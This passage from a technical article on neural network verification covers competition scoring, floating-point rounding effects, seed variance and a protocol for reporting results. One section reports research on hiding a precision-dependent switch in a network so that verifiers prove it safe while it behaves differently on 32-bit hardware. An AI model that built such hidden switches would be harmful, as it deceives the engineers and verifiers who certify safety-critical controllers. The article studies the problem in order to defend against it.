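Start-up times also change. CORA's fell from 10.9 seconds in VNN-COMP 2025 to 1.0 second in 2026. PyRAT's rose from 6.0 to 7.5 seconds, possibly because it ran on a CPU-only machine in 2025 and one with a GPU in 2026. The competition measures start-up times and adjusts each tool's time limit to account for them, so these changes should not affect the verdicts. If an engineer sets a time limit without this adjustment, a longer start-up leaves less time for verification.

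Proofs from an old version can also turn out to be wrong, as the average pooling bug showed, so a verdict means little unless you know which version of the tool produced it.

### Counterexamples that fail on another machine

Floating-point arithmetic rounds after every operation, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a network adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the property requires the sum to be at most 0.6. In the common 64-bit format,

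(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001,
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.

The property is violated under the first order but not under the second, so a tool that uses the first order would report a counterexample that a referee who uses the second would reject.

In VNN-COMP 2025, some counterexamples that had violated the property on the tool's machine no longer did so when the organisers checked them. Teams could choose between machines with and without a GPU. For each check, the organisers ran the network on the counterexample's input values with the standard program onnxruntime and ignored the output that the tool had reported. Kaulen and colleagues had not noticed this problem in earlier competitions.

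This is why they scored the regular track twice, once requiring an exact violation and once with a tolerance of one millionth.

| Tool | Score, no tolerance | Score, with tolerance | Errors, no tolerance | Errors, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
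| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place, although nobody had rerun either tool. The more lenient check for counterexamples produced more errors because each accepted counterexample refutes every reported proof of the same property. In total, 433 verdicts changed from correct proofs to errors. Each change lowered a tool's score by 160 points before scaling, because a correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

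For NeuralSAT and CORA the tolerance gave the fairer result, since their 30 additional errors match their wrong proofs on SoundnessBench.

A tolerance can also lead to a penalty for a correct proof. Suppose a network's largest possible output is 0.5999995 and the property requires at most 0.6. The property is true, but with a tolerance of one millionth, any input that produces 0.5999995 counts as a violation. Ladner and colleagues avoided this in 2026 with the rule described earlier: a tool earns points for finding a near miss, but the near miss doesn't refute another tool's proof.

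### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Rounding also affects proofs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output the network would produce with exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can produce on its actual hardware and order of operations.

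The order of operations can change the result of a floating-point sum. In exact arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 equals 1. The 64-bit floating-point format can't represent 2^53 + 1, so a program that adds from left to right, rounding down, gets 2^53 after the first step and 0 at the end. If the program computes 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 instead, it gets 1.

Suppose a verifier uses interval arithmetic with outward rounding and follows the second order. It computes the interval [1, 1], which is correct for exact arithmetic, and proves that the output is at least 1. If the deployed program uses the first order, it outputs 0. Running the verifier with more digits wouldn't help, because the error comes from rounding in the deployed program.

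With the first order, the verifier would have computed [0, 2], which contains both results. So a verifier could bound the deployed output if it were given the order of operations. But twenty numbers can be grouped for addition in about 8 × 10^21 ways, and a parallel program may use a different one on each run. Szász and colleagues knew of no verifier that is sound in such an environment.

They also showed that an attacker could exploit the gap. In the 32-bit format, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, while in the 64-bit format it gives 1. A network can contain this calculation as a hidden switch. With exact arithmetic the switch is always 1 and the network behaves well, so a theoretically sound verifier can prove it safe. On a 32-bit device the switch is 0 and activates different behaviour. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of operations, and these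 misled every verifier they tested.

Someone has to plant the switch in such a network. An engineer who trained the controller in-house faces less risk, because ordinary weights rarely include enormous numbers that cancel. A standard result from numerical analysis limits the rounding error in a 32-bit weighted sum of n terms to at most about n × 2^(−24) times the sum of the terms' absolute values, whatever order they are added in. For 20 terms no larger than 1, this bound is about 0.00002. For a hidden switch with terms of size 2^24, it is about 6, which would immediately look suspicious.

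Small errors can still matter when the network's output selects an action. If two ACAS Xu scores are almost equal, an error in the last digit can change the action from "clear of conflict" to a left turn.

### Verifying the code itself

Alternatively, software verifiers can in principle verify the program that will run on the device, including its rounding, because they use the exact rules of floating-point arithmetic.

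Manino and colleagues give an example of a property that is true for real numbers but false for the program. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the second input should give 16.00000286, but 32-bit numbers just above 16 are about 0.0000019 apart, so the program rounds the result up to 16.00000381. This makes the denominator slightly too large, so the quotient is slightly too small.

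A drop of 0.00000006 would not endanger a car, but it shows that a monotonicity property, such as "a longer gap never leads to less acceleration", can be proved and still be false for the code that the car runs.

Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs, to test how well software verifiers handle such problems. The programs range from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and the correct verdict for each is known in advance. On average, eight leading verifiers returned the correct verdict for 11 percent of the programs, a wrong one for 3 percent, and none for the remaining 86 percent. They couldn't reliably check more than one network layer at a time.

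The tools average three wrong verdicts for every eleven correct ones, so they are a poor basis for a safety argument and cannot currently replace a network verifier. They may still be useful for checking individual parts of the code.

The C standard doesn't specify the exact results of functions such as tanh, which depend on the mathematical library, so the same program can give different results on two devices. Manino and colleagues gave the verifiers explicit code for these functions, but this made little difference to the verifiers' performance.

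### Retraining changes the network

Training also uses random numbers, mainly to set the initial weights and the order of the examples, so retraining a controller with a different seed produces a different network. If the verifier reaches a different verdict on the new network, that isn't a sign that the verifier is unstable.

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) measured how much the training seed affects certified robustness. They trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the seed, until each reached 99.4 percent accuracy. They then gave α,β-CROWN five minutes per image to prove that small changes to the image couldn't alter the classification. They did the same for ten networks that detect frost in photographs of Mars. Within each task, they used the same 100 images for all ten networks.

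| Task | Largest change per pixel | Average share proved | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The digit networks' accuracy varied by only 0.057 points, so it was almost useless for predicting which of them would be easy to verify. An image counts only if the proof finishes in time, so a lower figure may mean that a network is less robust, that its robustness is harder to prove, or both.

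Chance differences on individual images can account for some of this spread. If every network had the same probability of passing each image, independently of the others, the share proved would vary by at most five points. Most of the spreads for Mars are only slightly larger than that, while those for the digits are far larger. Consistent with this, when Le and Cao split the images into two halves, networks that did well on one half of the digits also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.966. For the Mars images, the correlation was as low as 0.311.

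Le and Cao compared these spreads with 11 papers that propose ways to make networks more robust. The largest improvements in those papers range from 2 to 10 percentage points, and none of the papers gives a confidence interval. Some of the improvements may therefore be due to a lucky seed.

The networks in this study are image classifiers, and controllers may vary less. But Kessler and colleagues had only one adversarially trained network for their drone, so another seed might have changed CORA's result. Results also varied when Zhou and colleagues trained one of the SoundnessBench networks five times. Attacks missed 9, 10, 9, 9 and 4 counterexamples in the five versions.

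An engineer could train ten controllers and keep the one that is easiest to verify. Le and Cao object that the best network on one set of images may not be the best on another. Their objection is weaker when a controller's property is proved for every allowed state, because none of those states is left untested. It does apply to properties checked only around selected training points, like the drone's limit on sudden changes of command.

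### Which causes can be removed?

An engineer can remove most of the variation between runs, but usually at a cost in speed, accuracy or flexibility.

| Cause | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting points | fix the seed | none in time, but the result still depends on that seed |
| Order of cases | fix the seed and put queries into a standard form | extra processing, and possibly a slow order every time |
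| Parallel scheduling | use one processor or a fixed division of work | longer runs |
| Machine load | reserve a machine | idle capacity |
| Software version | archive the exact version in a container | no later bug fixes or speed-ups |
| Rounding in a counterexample | require a violation with a margin | very small violations remain unconfirmed |
| Rounding in the deployed program | prove a stricter limit or use fixed-point arithmetic | properties that only just hold become unprovable, or the network loses precision |

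Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable but not more representative. If a tool solves a query with 69 percent of seeds, then with a fixed seed it either solves the query on every run or fails on every run.

Putting queries into a standard form removes the influence of names and assertion order. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) tested this on *Mariposa*'s benchmarks but left out seed changes, which a standard form can't affect.

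Developers can also change the solver. Cebeci, Bjørner and Candea (2025) examined 11 unstable queries in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* and suggested that much of the instability comes from fixable engineering problems rather than a fundamental limit. *A Deeper Look at Depth* (2026) describes such a fix for how Z3 handles quantified formulas. In a test on 60 unstable queries, each with 99 variants and a limit of 60 seconds, the number with unstable outcomes fell from 27 to 6.

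After the fix, however, Z3 left slightly more queries without a definite answer. "Unknown" answers fell from 489 to 25, but timeouts rose from 1,813 to 2,399. Some queries became more stable because Z3 now failed on them consistently.

Fixed-point arithmetic stores numbers as whole multiples of a small unit, so addition is exact and its order doesn't matter as long as the numbers stay in range. Szász and colleagues mention it as a way to achieve practical soundness, because the rounding error has a known bound. For an existing controller, tightening the limit in the property is simpler than switching to fixed-point arithmetic. If rounding can change the cart's next position by at most 0.0001, a proof of |x'| ≤ 0.5999 for exact arithmetic guarantees |x'| ≤ 0.6 for the program.

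Variation in solving time can help an engineer who needs only one valid proof, because a proof from a sound verifier remains valid even if later runs time out. Suppose a verifier solves a query in ten seconds with half of all random seeds and needs an hour with the other half. A single 580-second run succeeds half the time, while five 116-second runs with different seeds take no longer in total and give a 97 percent chance of at least one success.

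## How should verifiers be compared?

VNN-COMP turns each tool's results into a single score, while ARCH-COMP publishes verdicts and times without ranking the tools. Each competition's rules affect which tools look good, so an engineer who relies on the results needs to know how the organisers obtained them.

### Machines and time limits in VNN-COMP

Whoever proposes a VNN-COMP benchmark sets a time limit for each instance, and these limits may total at most six hours per benchmark. The organisers don't always enforce this cap. In 2026, the limits totalled 15 hours for LinearizeNN and 11.5 hours for ml4acopf.

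Each team picks one of three rented Amazon machines of equal cost. The table combines the choices that Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues list for 2025 and 2026:

| Virtual processors | Memory | GPU | Tools in 2025 | Tools in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61 GB | V100 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 128 GB | A10G | 4 | 10 |
| 64 | 256 GB | none | 3 | 3 |

Equal cost is a reasonable basis for comparing such different machines, but the competition measures only how long each query takes. König's doctoral thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (Leiden University, 2025), points out that a CPU-based verifier can solve a separate query on each core, while a GPU-based one uses the whole GPU for a single query. If a CPU tool needs 60 seconds per query on one core and a GPU tool needs 5 seconds, the CPU tool finishes 64 queries in one minute on 64 cores, while the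 GPU tool takes more than five minutes. The competition would still record the GPU tool as 12 times as fast.

### What a wrong answer costs

A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" earns nothing. Earlier competitions gave a bonus for speed, but in 2025 and 2026 the score did not depend on how quickly a verifier answered within the time limit.

The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. A tool with a negative total gets zero. Here is an invented benchmark with 60 instances:

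| Tool | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 0 | 25 | 350 | 100 |
| B | 45 | 1 | 14 | 450 − 150 = 300 | 86 |
| C | 50 | 4 | 6 | 500 − 600 = −100 | 0 |

B's single wrong answer cancels 15 right ones, so B scores the same as a tool that solved only 30 instances. A wrong answer also lost α,β-CROWN first place on SoundnessBench in 2026. It answered 59 of 60 queries correctly, but vibecheck won with 53 correct answers and no wrong ones.

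Even with the penalty, a tool can gain points by guessing. A guess that is right with probability p earns 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive if p is above 93.75 percent. A tool that is wrong once in 20 proofs would therefore gain points by reporting them, although no engineer should accept that error rate in a safety argument.

The penalty also has a limit, because a benchmark score can't fall below zero. On the sentence-classification benchmark safeNLP in 2026, NeuralSAT had 963 correct answers and 86 penalties, for a total of −3,270 points. Its benchmark score was therefore zero, and more errors would not have lowered it. If it had answered "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have scored 89 points there and overtaken PyRAT for third place overall.

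Scaling gives each benchmark equal weight, so the weight of a single instance varies widely between benchmarks. In 2026, a traffic-sign query was worth 2.8 points, about 30 times as much as a safeNLP query at 0.09 points. α,β-CROWN finished 65 points ahead of vibecheck, and 39 of those points came from solving 14 more traffic-sign queries.

### Who chooses the problems

The competing teams vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark goes into the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and the others go into the extended track if they get at least one vote. The teams also proposed at least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, and the α,β-CROWN team alone proposed seven.

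A team could propose and vote for problems that suit its own tool. The 2026 scores are no evidence that this decided the winner, because vibecheck scored 646 on the α,β-CROWN team's seven benchmarks and α,β-CROWN scored 644. But the votes do determine what the ranking measures, and controllers are only a small part of that.

Proposers also choose which queries to include, and some remove the easy ones. For CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, two image benchmarks, the α,β-CROWN team removed every query that basic CROWN bounds could prove. This leaves more of the six hours for queries that distinguish the tools. But SuperSimple, which uses CROWN bounds without splitting, proved nothing on either benchmark, and a reader unaware of the filter might conclude that such bounds are useless for these networks.

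Leaving easy queries in can make a benchmark too easy to distinguish good tools from basic ones. For example, SuperSimple, a basic tool, solved 149 of 150 queries in a malware-detection benchmark. Its developer entered it partly to identify such benchmarks.

A benchmark can also depend on which tool was used to measure the difficulty of its queries. For a set of 60 queries about networks trained to be provably robust, the proposer sorted candidates by how long α,β-CROWN took on them. α,β-CROWN had failed to settle 18 of the 60 within 1,000 seconds, but another verifier might settle some of those easily.

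### ARCH-COMP: one server and no ranking

In ARCH-COMP, the tools run in containers on one server. *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026) describes the procedure. A team uploads its code with a Dockerfile, which contains the instructions for building the container. The server runs the code and shows the team the results and a log. If something looks wrong, the team can revise its code and resubmit it. Once the team is satisfied, the code and results go into a public archive, with a script that repeats the whole evaluation.

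This makes the results easier to check than those in most papers. But because teams can resubmit, a published time may be the best of several attempts.

Holzinger and Ladner acknowledge that participants usually know every problem in advance and tune their tools to it, while outside users typically keep the default settings. The organisers have therefore tried secret benchmarks, but only in the category for plants with affine dynamics. The neural network category used the same 12 known benchmarks in 2026 as in 2025, which gave teams another year to tune their tools. Sasaki and colleagues defend the reuse, arguing that several problems remain open and that a fixed set shows progress from year to year.

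VNN-COMP partly guards against tuning. According to its website, the organisers ask proposers for a program that generates instances from a seed, and in 2025 teams had to fix their settings before the organisers released the final instances. Teams can still tune to the networks, which they know in advance. A seed also doesn't help with ACAS Xu, which still uses its original ten properties.

The controllers in ARCH-COMP have at most five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Sasaki and colleagues would like larger networks, more complicated plants and harder specifications. Control engineers probably need the more complicated plants most urgently. The gliding drone's network was smaller than those in the competition, but the drone's aerodynamics had to be simplified before CORA could analyse the system.

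Tools can also solve different versions of the same problem, as immrax did with the single pendulum. Such results belong in separate tables.

### When nobody knows the right answer

VNN-COMP's organisers usually don't know whether a property is true. A tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, but a reported proof needs no supporting evidence and counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

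This rule is especially weak on benchmarks with few false properties. In the 2026 regular track, a program that returned "verified" for every query without analyzing the network would have scored 100 on each of the four benchmarks where no tool found a counterexample. On LinearizeNN, which has 59 true properties and one false one, it would have earned 590 − 150 = 440 of the maximum 600 points. Its total of about 473 would have put it ahead of SobolBox.

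The organisers would notice such an entry immediately, but they could more easily miss a bug that occasionally reports a timeout as a proof.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed one of those four benchmarks, which concerns vision transformers. The team removed images for which a gradient attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, and warned that the benchmark might therefore fail to reveal unsound tools. In 2026, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123. We can't tell from the published results whether ACT found a better method or its proofs are wrong, as Marabou's were on vision transformers in 2023.

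Because scores are scaled, such a result also changes other tools' scores. ACT's 200 proofs reduced α,β-CROWN's score on this benchmark from 100 to 61.5. Without those proofs, all the scores would change, but the overall ranking would stay the same.

### Problems with known answers

SAT ReLU, the benchmark of true-or-false puzzles, avoids this problem because its creator, Edoardo Manino, generated every puzzle with a known answer. The puzzles have up to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. A puzzle with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs and one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons.

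Four tools solved all 100 puzzles in 2026. CORA solved 99 and received one penalty, and SuperSimple received 14 penalties. But a tool that passes this test may still be unsound on other networks. The test networks contain only ReLUs, so bugs such as Marabou's errors with tanh would not show up.

Known answers also help only if the scoring uses them, and Ladner and colleagues still list that as a plan for the future.

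ReluSplitter makes existing problems harder without changing their answers. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, one of NeuralSAT's developers, designed it to turn stable neurons into unstable ones while preserving what the network computes. To see how this is possible, take a neuron whose input p always lies between 1 and 3. It is always active, so its output is simply p. The same value can be written as

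p = 2 + ReLU(p − 2) − ReLU(2 − p).

Both new neurons are unstable, because p − 2 and 2 − p each range from −1 to 1. A verifier that has to split them checks four cases instead of one.

The VNN-COMP version starts from ACAS Xu and three image benchmarks, and allows tools three times as long on the modified networks. The original and modified networks are equivalent apart from rounding, so a tool that verifies one and falsifies the other has made a mistake. An engineer could run the same check on their own controller.

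ReluSplitter's networks are no longer difficult for the leading tools. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved all 120 queries, while PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple 52. The difficulty is also artificial, because training wouldn't normally produce the pairs of neurons that cause it. A verifier could be programmed to recognise and remove these pairs.

### Proofs that another program can check

A proof certificate would let the organisers check a "verified" answer much as they now check a counterexample. For the cart and the claim x' ≤ 0.6, consider the case where neuron 1 is inactive and neuron 2 is active. A violation would have to satisfy

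x ≤ 1, x' = 0.5x and x' > 0.6.

Multiplying the first condition by 0.5 gives 0.5x ≤ 0.5, so x' ≤ 0.5, which contradicts the third. The certificate for this case is the list of multipliers. A complete certificate contains one list for every case and the splits that produced the cases. The checker confirms that the splits cover all possibilities and that each list leads to a contradiction. It doesn't have to search, so it can be a short program, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

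The main difficulty is the size of the certificate. β-CROWN needed about 208,000 subproblems per query on the image classifier described earlier. If each subproblem required 1,000 multipliers of 8 bytes, the certificate would be about 1.7 gigabytes. The certificate for a small controller with a few hundred cases would be far smaller.

Marabou can produce certificates, and NeuralSAT's developers have published work on generating and checking them. Ladner and colleagues still describe requiring certificates in VNN-COMP as a longer-term goal, as the 2025 report did. Neither report gives figures for how much time certificates add.

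Software verification has more developed ways of comparing verifiers. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, the 2026 report on the field's main competition, evaluates verifiers and also validators, which check other tools' results. For the recently introduced SV-LIB format, the competition had three verifiers and one validator.

A certificate can't show that the property was the right one to prove. It also wouldn't reveal a mistake in the plant model or a starting set that is accidentally empty.

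### Does the best tool make the others unnecessary?

A ranking by total score suggests that an engineer needs only the winner. König tested this idea on 79 image classifiers, with 100 images for each and eight verifiers in their default settings. The experiments used about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time. These are the results for ReLU networks without pooling layers:

| Images | Verifiers | Queries | Solved by at least one | Solved by all |
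|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | five for CPUs | 2,500 | 1,913 | 42 |
| Handwritten digits | three for GPUs | 2,500 | 2,308 | 948 |
| Small colour photos | five for CPUs | 2,500 | 972 | 0 |
| Small colour photos | three for GPUs | 2,500 | 2,364 | 1,048 |

A single weak tool is enough to make the last column small, so the large gaps between the last two columns don't prove that the tools complement one another. König therefore also calculated each tool's marginal contribution, which is the number of queries that no other tool solved, and its Shapley value, which divides the credit for each query equally among the tools that solved it.

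Suppose tool A solves queries 1 to 80, tool B solves 1 to 78, and tool C solves 81 to 100:

| Tool | Solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 2 | 41 |
| B | 78 | 0 | 39 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Verifier C solves the fewest queries, but an engineer who already has A would solve 20 more by adding C and none by adding B.

König found that the top verifiers strongly complemented one another in this way. In the VNN-COMP 2022 results, nnenum and another tool, PeregriNN, also each solved many queries that the other could not.

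These findings are now mainly of historical interest, because the study took most of its tools from the 2021 and 2022 competitions. In VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN solved at least as many queries as any other tool on 22 of the 24 regular benchmarks. On 13 of them it solved every query, so another tool could only improve on its speed. But the teams had tuned their tools for the competition, so only a new study like König's could show whether α,β-CROWN leads by as much with default settings on an unfamiliar controller.

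### The results come from single runs

The VNN-COMP reports for 2025 and 2026 and the ARCH-COMP report for 2026 give one result per tool and problem, and none mentions repeated runs or gives a spread. Seeds, scheduling and machine load can all change a verdict near the time limit, so small differences in these tables are weak evidence that one tool is better than another.

In VNN-COMP 2026, Bright finished 16 points ahead of n2v, in seventh place. The cersyve benchmark has only 12 queries, worth 8.3 points each, and n2v solved six of them. Solving two more would have put it ahead of Bright. On TinyImageNet, vibecheck beat α,β-CROWN 178 queries to 177, a difference that another run could easily reverse.

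### A protocol for reporting results

The following steps would avoid most of these problems, both in published comparisons and in an engineer's own tests.

1. Describe the exact problem, including the network file, the plant's equations, the starting set, the property and the time limit. State whether the controller holds its command between readings.
2. Run each tool at least ten times with different seeds, and report how many runs ended in each verdict. If all ten runs succeed, the tool's true success rate is above 74 percent with 95 percent confidence. Thirty successes out of thirty raise this to 90 percent.
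3. Give the median time and the range as well as the mean.
4. Count timeouts explicitly. Suppose a tool solves nine queries in one second each and times out on the tenth after 100 seconds. Its average over solved queries is one second, but its average over all ten is at least 10.9 seconds.
5. List wrong answers separately, so that a high total score can't hide them.
6. State the version and all settings. Report results with default settings too, and say how much time went into tuning.
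7. Archive the finished container as well as its Dockerfile. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) warns that container images can become unavailable unless someone stores them, and that they usually work on only one type of processor.
8. Name the machine and assign each run fixed cores and nearby memory. Wendler (2026), in *Reliable Benchmarking*, notes that some processors now combine up to three kinds of core, and that memory access speed depends on which core a program uses. Both can distort a comparison if the operating system assigns cores freely.
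9. Replay every counterexample on a different machine and report by how much it violates the property. In a closed loop, use a validated simulation.
10. Back up "verified" answers with a certificate where the tool can produce one. Otherwise, test the tool on problems with known answers that use the same types of layer and activation function as the controller.

Running each tool ten times is practical for one controller but expensive for a competition. The time limits in VNN-COMP 2026 add up to 147.5 hours per tool, or about 1,900 hours for all 13 tools, and Ladner and colleagues already describe the cost of the Amazon machines as high. Repeating everything ten times could take up to 19,000 hours. Running a random twentieth of the queries ten more times would add only about half the original running time, and would show how large a difference in score must be to exceed the variation between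 runs.
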